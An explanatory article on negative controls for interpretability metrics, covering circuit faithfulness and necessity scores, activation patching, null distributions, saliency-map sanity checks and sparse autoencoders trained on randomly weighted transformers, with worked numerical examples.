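# Negative controls for faithfulness and causal-necessity metrics in interpretability

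## What faithfulness and necessity metrics measure

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Engineers don't specify the computation a network learns, so researchers have to work it out by experiment. They usually make claims about part of a network, such as that a certain group of components completes a certain kind of sentence, and grade these claims with numerical scores. A faithfulness metric scores how well an explanation matches what the network computes. A test of causal necessity checks whether removing a part damages the behaviour under study. A negative control tests the score itself by applying it to something that ought to fail, such as a network with random weights.

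### Activations, components, circuits and sparse autoencoders

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer turns each token (a word or word fragment) into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The intermediate numbers are the network's activations. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read from. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that the state at any layer is therefore roughly the sum of the input and all the component outputs so far. It is then natural to ask what happens when one term is removed from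 the sum.

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that, according to its discoverers, carries out a task. The best-studied case is indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour in the language model GPT-2 Small to a circuit of attention heads. Researchers usually measure the behaviour by the logit difference. A logit is the raw score the network gives a candidate next token, and the logit difference here is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John".

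Attention heads and single neurons often take part in several unrelated jobs, which makes circuits built from them hard to read. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers finer units. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

activation = (strength of feature 1 × direction of feature 1) + (strength of feature 2 × direction of feature 2) + … + constant + error

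Training reduces the error and keeps most of the feature strengths at zero. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the small model Pythia-70M. The SAEs had 64 times as many features as there were numbers in the activation, but the error term still accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance. They included the error term as a separate part of the circuit so that the analysis covered the whole activation.

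### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means replacing a part's activation or weights with something uninformative and seeing what changes. Zero ablation replaces an activation with zeros. Mean ablation uses the part's average over a dataset, which is slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. Resample ablation uses the part's value on another input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the argument for resampling, which is that zeros and averages both push the network too far from states it could really reach. A behaviour may then collapse because the network is in an unrealistic state rather than because the part mattered. Changing the ablation method can also reverse the ranking of circuit discovery methods, which is partly why *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, uses six kinds of test.

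Activation patching is a more targeted version of the same idea. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the network:

1. Run it on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved value from the clean run.

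If the third run produces "Paris" and the second did not, the patched component matters for the answer insofar as the two prompts differ. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a prompt about the Colosseum. Patching in activations from the same prompt in Italian locates the parts that deal with language, while using a prompt about the Louvre locates those that deal with the landmark. Patching gives no information about anything that both prompts share.

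Patching clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) shows which parts are enough to restore the behaviour. Patching corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) shows which parts are necessary for it.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A part is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it damages that behaviour. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that neither property implies the other, and use two toy circuits to show why.

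If component C is active only when both A and B are active (an AND gate), corrupting A alone breaks the output, so A is necessary. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run does not bring the output back, because B is still corrupted, so A is not sufficient. If C is instead active when either A or B is active (an OR gate), restoring A alone brings the output back, so A is sufficient. Corrupting A alone does no harm, because B is still active, so A is not necessary. This difference also affects circuit searches. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes a greedy search that uses denoising on an AND gate. Restoring one input has no effect, so the search discards that input and ends up with at most half of the gate.

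Real networks contain both AND and OR gates. An attention head that depends on an earlier one behaves like an AND gate. Backup heads act as OR gates, doing little in normal operation but becoming active when a researcher disables the heads that usually perform the task. In the indirect-object circuit, ablating the heads that copy the right name causes backup heads to copy it instead. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that such backups compensate for about 70% of the lost effect. An ablation test can therefore greatly understate how much a component contributes in normal operation.

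A sufficiency test can also pass when the proposed circuit leaves out necessary components. In another of their examples, a network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an early attention head and a later neuron. Restoring the neuron's clean activation is enough to recover "Prize", even though the head is necessary in normal operation. The restored activation already contains the head's contribution because it comes from a run in which the head worked normally. Recovering the behaviour by restoring a late component therefore shows that the component is part of the computation, but much of that computation may happen earlier. Ablating everything outside the proposed circuit is the harder test, because the behaviour survives only if the circuit contains the whole chain.

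Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on causal inference in interpretability, that patching studies often claim more than they establish. In a typical study, researchers show that intervening on a set of components changes a behaviour, then call the set "the mechanism". That wording implies that the set is necessary and unique. The experiment establishes neither, because other pathways might produce the behaviour equally well. In the paper's pilot study, language models labelled 186 claims from 50 papers, and the wording of roughly half allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported.

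Joshi and colleagues also set a stricter standard for necessity than most of the field. They treat necessity as the claim that, for a particular input, the output would have been different without a given part. To defend that claim, a researcher needs a model of what else stays fixed when the part is removed. Ordinary ablation studies and the necessity scores in current use measure something weaker, the average effect of one kind of removal over one set of prompts. Joshi and colleagues still regard testing in both directions as a practical step forward.

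### The formulas

Let m be a measure of the behaviour, such as the logit difference, averaged over a set of prompts. Write M for the full model, C for the circuit, and ∅ for the model with everything ablated. Marks and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(C) is the score with every part outside the circuit ablated. Subtracting m(∅) matters because a fully ablated model may still score above zero. With mean ablation, for instance, the averages carry general information about the task, though none about the particular prompt. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, adopted the same formula because it gives fixed meanings to 0 (the circuit recovers nothing beyond the ablated model) and 1 (the circuit matches the full model on m).

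For necessity, researchers ablate the circuit and keep its complement, M∖C. Marks and colleagues compute the faithfulness of this complement, which should ideally be 0. The necessity drop is 1 minus that figure:

necessity drop = 1 − (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)) = (m(M) − m(M∖C)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose four runs give these average logit differences:

| Run | Score |
|---|---|
| Full model | 3.0 |
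| Everything ablated | 0.5 |
| Circuit alone | 2.6 |
| Model without the circuit | 1.0 |

Faithfulness is (2.6 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 0.84, meaning the circuit recovers 84% of the gap between the ablated and the full model. The complement, which is the model with the circuit removed, recovers (1.0 − 0.5) / 2.5 = 0.20 of that gap, so the necessity drop is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80.

If the contributions of the circuit and its complement were additive, faithfulness and the necessity drop would be equal. Here the circuit recovers 0.84 and its complement 0.20. These sum to slightly more than 1, which suggests mild redundancy. The toy gates are the extreme cases. If A is the proposed circuit and B is the rest of the network, A has a faithfulness of 0 and a necessity drop of 1 in the AND gate, and a faithfulness of 1 and a necessity drop of 0 in the OR gate. Something similar happens in practice. *Query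 Circuits* (2025) found low scores for the complements of its circuits and took them as support for necessity, but noted that a circuit and its complement can both score low when neither is self-sufficient.

Some papers do not subtract the baseline. Barez and colleagues define necessity as 1 − m(M∖C) / m(M), which gives 0.67 for the example, and sufficiency as m(C) / m(M), which gives 0.87. An empty circuit would score 0.5 / 3.0, or 0.17, on sufficiency. Two papers can therefore report different numbers for identical experiments, and a reader has to check which formula each one uses before comparing scores.

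The normalised score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Some attention heads consistently make the right answer less likely. A circuit that omits them can score above 1, and one that also omits half of the helpful heads may look complete when it is not. Mueller and colleagues use separate measures for two goals that the word "faithfulness" had covered. One scores circuits higher for performing the task well, and the other penalises any departure from the full model, in either direction. Both average over many circuit sizes, so the result does not depend on one arbitrary cut-off.

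Cut-offs are common nonetheless. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%. The circuit in the example would miss that cut-off by one percentage point. Published values can be much lower. The 86-node circuit that Marks and colleagues chose to annotate by hand had a faithfulness of only 0.21, even though they needed fewer than 100 SAE features and error terms to account for most of Pythia-70M's performance on subject-verb agreement. With neurons, they needed about 1,500 to account for half of it.

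SAEs and other methods that regenerate an activation call for a different measure, the fraction of variance explained. If h is the true activation, r its reconstruction and μ the average activation, then

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (mean of ‖h − r‖²) / (mean of ‖h − μ‖²)

Variance explained is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always returns the average activation. If activations lie at a mean squared distance of 50 from their average and the reconstruction has a mean squared error of 5, the score is 0.90. The SAEs of Marks and colleagues explained 85 to 99% of the variance. The score doesn't measure whether the reconstruction also predicts what the network does next.

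### Scores without an answer to check against

If researchers knew the true circuit, they could grade a proposed one directly by counting how many of its connections are correct and how many true connections it misses. To do this for the indirect-object task, Mueller and colleagues had to train a model with a known circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes Tracr, a tool that supplies synthetic transformers whose circuits are also known.

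In models with known circuits, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score is not always the better one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran automated discovery methods on such models, using 30 random seeds per task, and compared circuits of equal size found by the same method. In some comparisons, the circuit with higher faithfulness behaved worse on held-out data, which neither circuit size nor the discovery method can explain.

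The logit difference can mislead because it can rise when a patch merely damages the network. In a corrupted run, the network usually scores the wrong answer higher than the right one, so damage that evens out its scores lowers the wrong answer's score and raises the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers' scores separately.

Unless a language model was designed around a known circuit, researchers usually do not know its true mechanism. A faithfulness score of 0.84 might come from a correct explanation, from one of several circuits that would score equally well, or from a quirk of the ablation. Researchers cannot tell which from the score alone, so they have to test the metric itself on cases where they already know what the result should be.

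## What a negative control is and what it can show

A negative control is a case built to lack the property a metric is meant to detect, so the metric should give it a low score. If the control scores high, something other than that property can produce high scores, and it may also account for the score of the explanation being tested.

The comparison is clearest when the control differs from the real candidate only in the property being tested. A matched control therefore shares the candidate's size, norm, frequency or similar traits. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), for instance, compares labelled groups of features with random groups that have the same number of features, the same spread over the network's layers and the same eligibility for selection, so that only the fit to the concept differs.

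### Origins in the laboratory and in epidemiology

Laboratory biologists routinely use negative controls. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025), in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, describe a search for drugs that stop bacteria from forming a protective film. The negative control uses no compound and should show 0% inhibition. If the film fails to grow there, something other than the drugs is suppressing it, and the researchers cannot credit the drugs with the inhibition.

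Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010), in *Negative Controls*, proposed the same precaution for observational studies in epidemiology. Researchers in these studies do not assign exposures, so a hidden common cause can make two unrelated things rise and fall together. Someone studying whether air pollution increases deaths can check whether pollution on a given day is associated with deaths on the day before. Pollution cannot have caused those earlier deaths, so any association must have another cause, perhaps the season.

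The example that interpretability researchers cite most readily comes from neuroscience. In 2009 a team put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains, the analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

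### Baselines, null distributions and positive controls

Even in the laboratory sciences, the term "negative control" is used loosely. Hunter and colleagues found it applied both to patients who received standard care and to patients who received nothing. In interpretability, it helps to distinguish negative controls from three related concepts.

A baseline is a method to improve on, such as an older method for finding circuits. The baseline may be good, so a new method that only matches it may still be correct. A negative control should do badly, so only matching it is a much more serious problem.

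A null distribution is the spread of scores from many negative controls, which researchers use to set a threshold. One random circuit might score well by luck, while a hundred of them show how common such luck is. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the standard calculation:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the real candidate) / (1 + number of controls)

A small p means controls rarely do as well as the real candidate. The smallest possible p is 1/21 (about 0.048) with 20 controls and about 0.01 with 100.

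The paper also reports an experiment in which a baseline and a null distribution lead to different conclusions. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's activations, were trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using activations from BERT, an early language model. At every layer the probes did far better than the baseline of random guessing. The null distribution came from training the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. No layer of the real BERT was statistically distinguishable from these copies.

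A positive control has the property the metric is meant to detect, so the metric should give it a high score. In the drug search, it was an antibiotic that stops the film completely. Without a positive control, a test that rejects everything would look like a strict one.

### When a pass counts as evidence

Passing a test is evidence for an explanation only in so far as real explanations pass more often than empty ones. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures this with two rates:

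null acceptance rate = negative controls accepted / negative controls tested

positive acceptance rate = positive controls accepted / positive controls tested

The strength of a pass is the positive rate divided by the null rate. Suppose two tests both accept 90% of positive controls. The first also accepts 60% of negative controls, so its ratio is 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5. The second accepts 5% of negative controls, so its ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18.

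By Bayes' theorem, a pass multiplies the odds that an explanation is correct by this ratio. If a researcher initially gives an explanation a 20% chance of being correct, the odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. Passing the first test raises them to 0.375, a probability of 27%. Passing the second raises them to 4.5, a probability of 82%. The calculation assumes that the controls resemble the correct and incorrect explanations the researcher might encounter.

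Failing the first test is still informative. The test rejects 10% of positive controls and 40% of negative ones, so a failure divides the odds that an explanation is good by four. A permissive test can therefore be a reasonable way to discard bad explanations even if it is a poor way to confirm good ones.

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, a paper on false positives from generative AI, use the same ratio and argue that the null rate usually determines it, because good candidates tend to pass most tests and the positive rate is often already close to 1. They give the example of software that reconstructs what a person saw from recordings of brain activity. If the test is whether the picture looks realistic, genuine reconstructions might pass 95% of the time and spurious ones 90%, because the image generator makes everything look realistic. The ratio is then 1.06. If the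 test is whether the reconstruction can be used to identify the true image among 100 images, the rates might be 90% and 1%, for a ratio of 90.

A pass is weaker evidence when a researcher has tried many candidates. Suppose a researcher examines 20 circuits with the stricter of the two tests above and reports one that passes. If all 20 are empty and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The ratio for "at least one circuit passed" can then be no higher than 1 / 0.64, or about 1.6. Kamitani and Shirakawa therefore want the control to go through the whole analysis, including the search and the choice of what to report. A control that covers only the last step underestimates how often empty candidates pass.

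An explanation can be correct even when a control scores just as well. The part of the model under study may do what the researcher thinks, but by a route that the experiment did not measure. In such cases, Eftekharizadeh (2026) concludes only "not established" in *What Would Falsify It?*, a paper on whether language models' accounts of their own answers reflect how the models reached those answers.

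### The circuit example again

The circuit in the worked example had a faithfulness of 0.84, far above the 0 of an empty circuit. But suppose random circuits with the same number of components average 0.80. Then almost any circuit of that size would recover most of the behaviour, perhaps because it includes most of the network, and a score of 0.84 would be weak evidence that these particular components matter more than others.

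Whether a circuit's advantage over random circuits could be luck depends on how much the random circuits' scores vary. Suppose the proposed circuit scores 0.84, the random circuits average 0.80, and the full model scores 1.00. If 9 of 100 random circuits reach 0.84, p is 10/101, or about 0.10, and the result could easily be luck. If the random circuits all fall between 0.78 and 0.82, p is 1/101, or about 0.01, and luck is a poor explanation. A small p shows that the difference is probably real, but it doesn't show that the difference is large. Here the proposed circuit covers only 0.04 of the 0.20 between the average random circuit and the full model.

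Comparing a proposed circuit with a random one may favour the proposed circuit if an algorithm found it by searching thousands of circuits for the highest score, because the random circuit was not selected for its score. A stricter control would run the same search where there is nothing to find, for example on a network with random weights.

### What a control can break

A claim about a circuit or feature involves a trained model, an explanation of it, and a task or hypothesis the explanation concerns. A control can break any one of these and leave the other two intact.

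| What the control breaks | Example | What a low control score rules out | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Run the same method on a network with random weights | The score comes from the architecture, the input data or the method, with no need for training | Whether another explanation of the trained model would score as well |
| The explanation | Score a random circuit of equal size in the trained model | Any explanation of that size would do | Whether the method would also produce a high-scoring explanation where there is nothing to explain |
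| The task or hypothesis | Scramble the labels and repeat the analysis | The method is flexible enough to fit anything | Whether the model uses the information that the method found |

The film-review experiment belongs in the first row. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) belongs in the second because it leaves the language model intact and freezes part of the SAE instead of training it. The third row is based on the "control task", introduced by Hewitt and Liang in 2019, which a probe can solve only by memorising. *Inside the Scorer* (2026), a study of how language models grade essays, adapts their principle that a probe's accuracy is meaningful only when compared with its accuracy on such a task.

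Controls in the same row can also give different results. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) broke an SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2b in two ways and ran both versions on six benchmarks. The first version had its directions shuffled among the features, so each feature was active on the same text as before but stood for the wrong direction in the activation. This version scored practically the same as the original on three benchmarks, because they depend only on when features are active, but its scores on the other three collapsed.

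The second version used random features, with about as many active at once as in the original. It scored well below the original on all six benchmarks, so a researcher who ran only this control would have missed the problem with the first three. It scored 0.744 on one benchmark, which tests how well a few features can predict a label. Anyone who saw only that score might have mistaken the random features for a weak but meaningful SAE.

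### Diagnosticity, an early formal measure

The first attempt to grade faithfulness metrics in this way predates most work on circuits and SAEs. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, studied explanations that give each word in a text a score for its importance to a classifier's decision. Different metrics ranked the same explanations in opposite orders, so the authors needed a way to choose between the metrics. They defined a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

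diagnosticity = P(metric ranks u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

In v, every word has a random importance score. The scores in u come from established methods, such as deleting a word and measuring how much the classifier's output changes. There are 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two classifiers.

The best metric for BERT was comprehensiveness, which measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls after the most important words are removed. It scored the real explanation above the random one in 76.7% of pairs. Sufficiency, which keeps only the most important words, did so in 73.6%. The worst metric, which checks whether deleting the single most important word changes the predicted class, did so in only 8.1%. Deleting one word rarely changes the class, so both explanations usually tied at zero.

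Diagnosticity depends only on which of the two scores is higher. A metric that always gave real explanations 0.84 and random ones 0.83 would have a diagnosticity of 100%, even though 0.83 would look like a good score to anyone who had not seen the controls.

The measure also assumes that the established methods are more faithful than random scores. Chan and colleagues could not verify this, since doing so would require the measure of faithfulness they were trying to validate. But they proved that if each pair is in the right order with probability at least 1 − ε, the estimate is off by less than ε. If up to one pair in ten is in the wrong order, the 76.7% could be off by up to 10 percentage points.

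*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) kept the assumption and used diagnosticity to compare newer metrics. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extended the measure to explanations in plain language and used edited models to tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

### When the control is not really empty

This reasoning depends on the control lacking the property in question. Kamitani and Shirakawa list three pitfalls, and interpretability has examples of each.

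Sometimes nobody can build a clean control, because removing the property also removes other things that affect the score, or because some of the property survives. For example, randomizing a network's weights erases what it has learned but not the information in its input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* found this with probes trained to identify parts of speech. The probes scored high even on randomized copies of BERT, because much of the answer is available from the words themselves and survives random layers. Only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, but the control scores show how much of it was already in the input, and only the improvement over those scores can be attributed to the trained model.

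Matching has limits too. Eftekharizadeh compared edits along different directions in a model's activations and scaled all the directions to the same length, but the edits still changed the activations by different amounts. Eftekharizadeh advises matching what one can, then measuring and reporting what still differs. Kamitani and Shirakawa suggest using several imperfect controls and checking whether their results agree.

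The second pitfall is a design that gives the answer away. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found an example in delphi, a tool that scores written explanations of features. In one of its tests, a judge sees a passage with some words marked and decides whether the marks fit the explanation. Half of the task is to reject passages with the marks in the wrong places. But delphi always marked the same position in those passages, and only 4.3% of the genuine ones had a mark there. A rule that rejects every passage with a mark at that position therefore classifies all the false passages and 95.7% of the genuine ones correctly, scoring 0.978 without using the explanation.

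A control can also be too easy to reject. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* examined a common method of labelling SAE features by the word that most often follows when the feature is active. The test rejected all 16 null features, but even the hardest to reject, a noisy copy of a real feature, had lost most of its association with the word. With only 16 null features, a test that accepts 17% of nulls on average would still have about a 5% chance of rejecting them all, if the results were independent.

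The third pitfall is to treat the null acceptance rate as a fixed property of a metric. The rate applies to one kind of control under one set of conditions, and may change with new data or a different control. Eftekharizadeh's main experiment is an example. Eftekharizadeh gave language models multiple-choice questions and a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. The sentence made three models much more likely to choose that answer. Eftekharizadeh then looked for a direction in the activations that represented the expert's choice, and edited the activations along that direction while the model explained its answer.

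In all three repetitions on the model with the largest effect, the edit did more than an edit along a random direction with matching geometry. Judged by that control, the model was using the expert's choice when it explained itself. Eftekharizadeh then repeated the whole fitting procedure with scrambled labels, so that the new direction could not represent the expert's choice. Editing along that direction reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect.

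## Controls that randomise the model

A trained network differs from an untrained one of the same design only in its weights. If an explanation reflects what the network learned, replacing those weights with random ones should change the explanation and lower its score. If nothing changes, the explanation must come from something else, such as the input, the architecture or the explanation method. The first tests, on image classifiers, checked whether the explanation changed. Later tests on language models checked whether its score fell.

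### Saliency maps and the first sanity checks

A saliency map marks the pixels that matter most to a classifier's decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly. Gradient maps look noisy, and researchers have devised many variants, often guided by how convincing the maps look. For example, guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero as it works backwards through the network, and produces much cleaner outlines.

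In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. They used Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, and smaller networks that classify handwritten digits or clothing. In the main test, they randomised the layer nearest the output, then the next layer down, and so on until no learned weights remained. At each step they compared the new map with the original. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest intact.

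In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training images' labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network did no better than guessing on new images, so any map that explains how images relate to their labels should look different for it than for a network trained on the true labels.

Plain gradient maps and GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer, passed both tests because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed. Their maps barely changed no matter how many layers were randomised, and guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit after the model was trained on shuffled labels.

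Integrated gradients and a simpler method, gradient × input, both multiply a gradient by the pixel values. The correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised if the comparison included whether each pixel counted for or against the class, but it stayed high if the comparison used only the size of each pixel's importance. The outline of a bird remained visible even after several blocks of layers had been randomised. Multiplying an image by random numbers preserves much of its shape, especially when the background is black and therefore zero.

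The failing methods produced maps much like those of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Adebayo and colleagues worked out why this can happen in a network with a single convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel depends on which units in the 3 × 3 patch around it are active. The same units are active throughout a uniform area, so the gradient is constant there, but the pattern of active units changes at an edge, which changes the gradient. Edges therefore show up in the map even if the weights are random.

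### Objections to the saliency tests

Yona and Greenfeld objected in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the result depends on the task. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object. A saliency map will highlight it both for a random network that responds to any bright shape and for a trained network that has learned to read the digit. The two maps can therefore match even if the method is accurate for both networks.

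Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should attend to something a random one would not single out. One network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. Others saw a digit with a rectangle or circle and had to name either the digit or the shape. Another saw two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks, since its maps highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks but not for the random ones.

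Yona and Greenfeld judged these differences by looking at example maps, a practice Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. Yona and Greenfeld's result does not overturn the original finding for the original images, but it shows that the same method can fail the test in one setting and pass it in another. It also shows that the test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient or guided backpropagation when both can pass it.

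Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between two tests. Guided backpropagation does worse than several gradient methods when the model's weights are randomised. But it clearly beat those methods when the researchers blurred the regions that each method's map rated most important and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. They found two causes for this conflict.

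One is the similarity measure. A common choice, the structural similarity index, includes this factor for two maps A and B:

(2 × covariance of A and B + c) / (variance of A + variance of B + c)

where c is a small constant. If A and B are unrelated, their covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, which counts as the best possible result. A method that drew random dots would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, so part of their good performance may come from the noise alone.

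The other cause is that randomising a network from the top leaves much of it working. Many image networks have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, the scores for its 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map should also stay much the same. Even without skip connections, the random upper layers can respond only to what the intact lower layers pass on, so a region that the lower layers don't respond to, such as the surface of a lake, stays unimportant.

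Strong activations also tend to stay influential when the weights are random. If one group of inputs to a unit is ten times as strong as another of the same size, and its total contribution is positive, a theorem in the paper shows that the weaker group's contribution is larger at most about 3% of the time. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

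Researchers still use the original procedure, and sometimes conclude more from it than it supports. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduced a new image classifier, randomised it layer by layer, and found that its maps changed a great deal. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the test supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the weights.

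In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two repairs to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). One of them, Smooth MPRT, averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing it with the map from the randomised network. They also randomised from the input upwards, so that intact lower layers could not pass on their features. Gradient methods did worse after averaging removed some of their noise. The largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so this kind of noise accounts for a small part of the differences.

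The second repair, Efficient MPRT, drops the similarity measure. It randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

score = (entropy after randomising − entropy before) / entropy before

Entropy here measures how evenly the importance values spread over their range. If it rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset. No method was consistently best, and no method's maps became as disordered as a random map. The researchers conclude that all ten methods underperform. That conclusion assumes that a faithful map of a random network should look random. This assumption is doubtful because a random convolutional layer produces orderly maps of edges.

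### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Research on language models turned to whether scores differ between trained and random networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each model. The embeddings in the table are the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input.

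| Version | What is random | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing | Everything |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | All weights, redrawn with the mean and variance of each original weight matrix | The architecture, the scale of the weights and a consistent vector for each token |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | All weights except the embeddings and the matching output matrix | The same, plus what training taught the embeddings |
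| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training began | The architecture and a consistent vector for each token |
| Noise control | The input vector, redrawn every time a token occurs | The trained weights |

Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activation had dimensions, with 32 active at once, and was trained on 100 million tokens of text. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each SAE. The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each feature from the passages that activated it most. In the delphi test described earlier, the same model then judged whether the marked words in a passage fitted the explanation. The score is the area under the ROC curve, a measure of classification accuracy on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

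On the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The results were similar in a second task, in which the judge picked out the passages where the feature was active. Heap and colleagues also measured how well the SAEs reconstructed activations, using the fraction of variance explained and the angle between each activation and its reconstruction. Here too, the random versions were generally closer to the trained model than to the noise control.

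With 70 million parameters, the random versions got relatively low interpretability scores, but the gap between random and trained versions narrowed as the models grew. This fits a 2023 result by Bricken and colleagues, who found that such scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

Training the SAEs on a billion tokens did not change the pattern, and neither did varying their size. Heap and colleagues also trained very small SAEs on the one-billion-parameter model, with only twice as many features as activation dimensions and four features active at once. Reconstruction was clearly worse, but the interpretability scores were similar. The scores can therefore fail to distinguish a poor SAE from a better one, as well as a random model from a trained one.

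Another common metric replaces an activation with its reconstruction and measures how much worse the language model's predictions become, compared with replacing the activation with zeros. Random weights are not a useful control for this metric because a random model predicts badly whether or not its activations are replaced.

The choice of random model also affected the comparison. On some measures, especially the total size of the feature activations in larger models, the step-0 version was further from the trained model than the re-randomised ones. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the scale of the weights, and re-randomising preserves the new scale. A researcher who used only the step-0 model as a control might have mistaken a difference in scale for evidence of learned structure.

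### What a random network preserves

A network with random weights still processes real text, and much of the structure of that text survives. Suppose an activation x is a mixture of a few active features, out of many possible ones:

x = Dz + noise

where z lists the strengths of the features, most of them zero, and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

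W changes the directions from D to WD but leaves z the same. An SAE trained on the new activations can be used to look for the same few features in the new directions. This doesn't require W to have learned any computation, as long as W doesn't map the directions too close together.

Real layers are not simple multiplications, so Heap and colleagues also ran toy experiments. They passed two kinds of data through a small random network. One was generated from 512 features packed into 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and the other was unstructured Gaussian noise. SAEs could represent the structured inputs with far fewer active features than the noise inputs. The difference was much smaller for the network's outputs, because the noise had become easier to represent sparsely. Random networks may therefore create some sparse structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues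 leave open which effect matters more in random transformers.

The noise control shows that the high interpretability scores depend on each token always having the same vector. This control had all the trained weights but meaningless token vectors, and it scored near chance. The re-randomised models had no trained weights in their layers, but their token vectors were consistent and they scored high.

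In the 6.9-billion-parameter model with every weight re-randomised, one feature at layer 20 was most active on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". A feature in the step-0 model responded to "trainers" whether the word meant shoes, people or medical simulators. Token identity was preserved through twenty random layers, but nothing in these examples suggests that the network distinguished a token's meanings.

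*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* measured how much of a more abstract kind of information survives random layers. It used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M as it read their names. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and probes still explained about 38% after the embeddings had passed through a full stack of random layers. The trained layers did better, and in the final layers the margin was far too large to be chance. The embeddings came from the trained model, so the experiment measures what training the layers adds, not what training the whole model adds.

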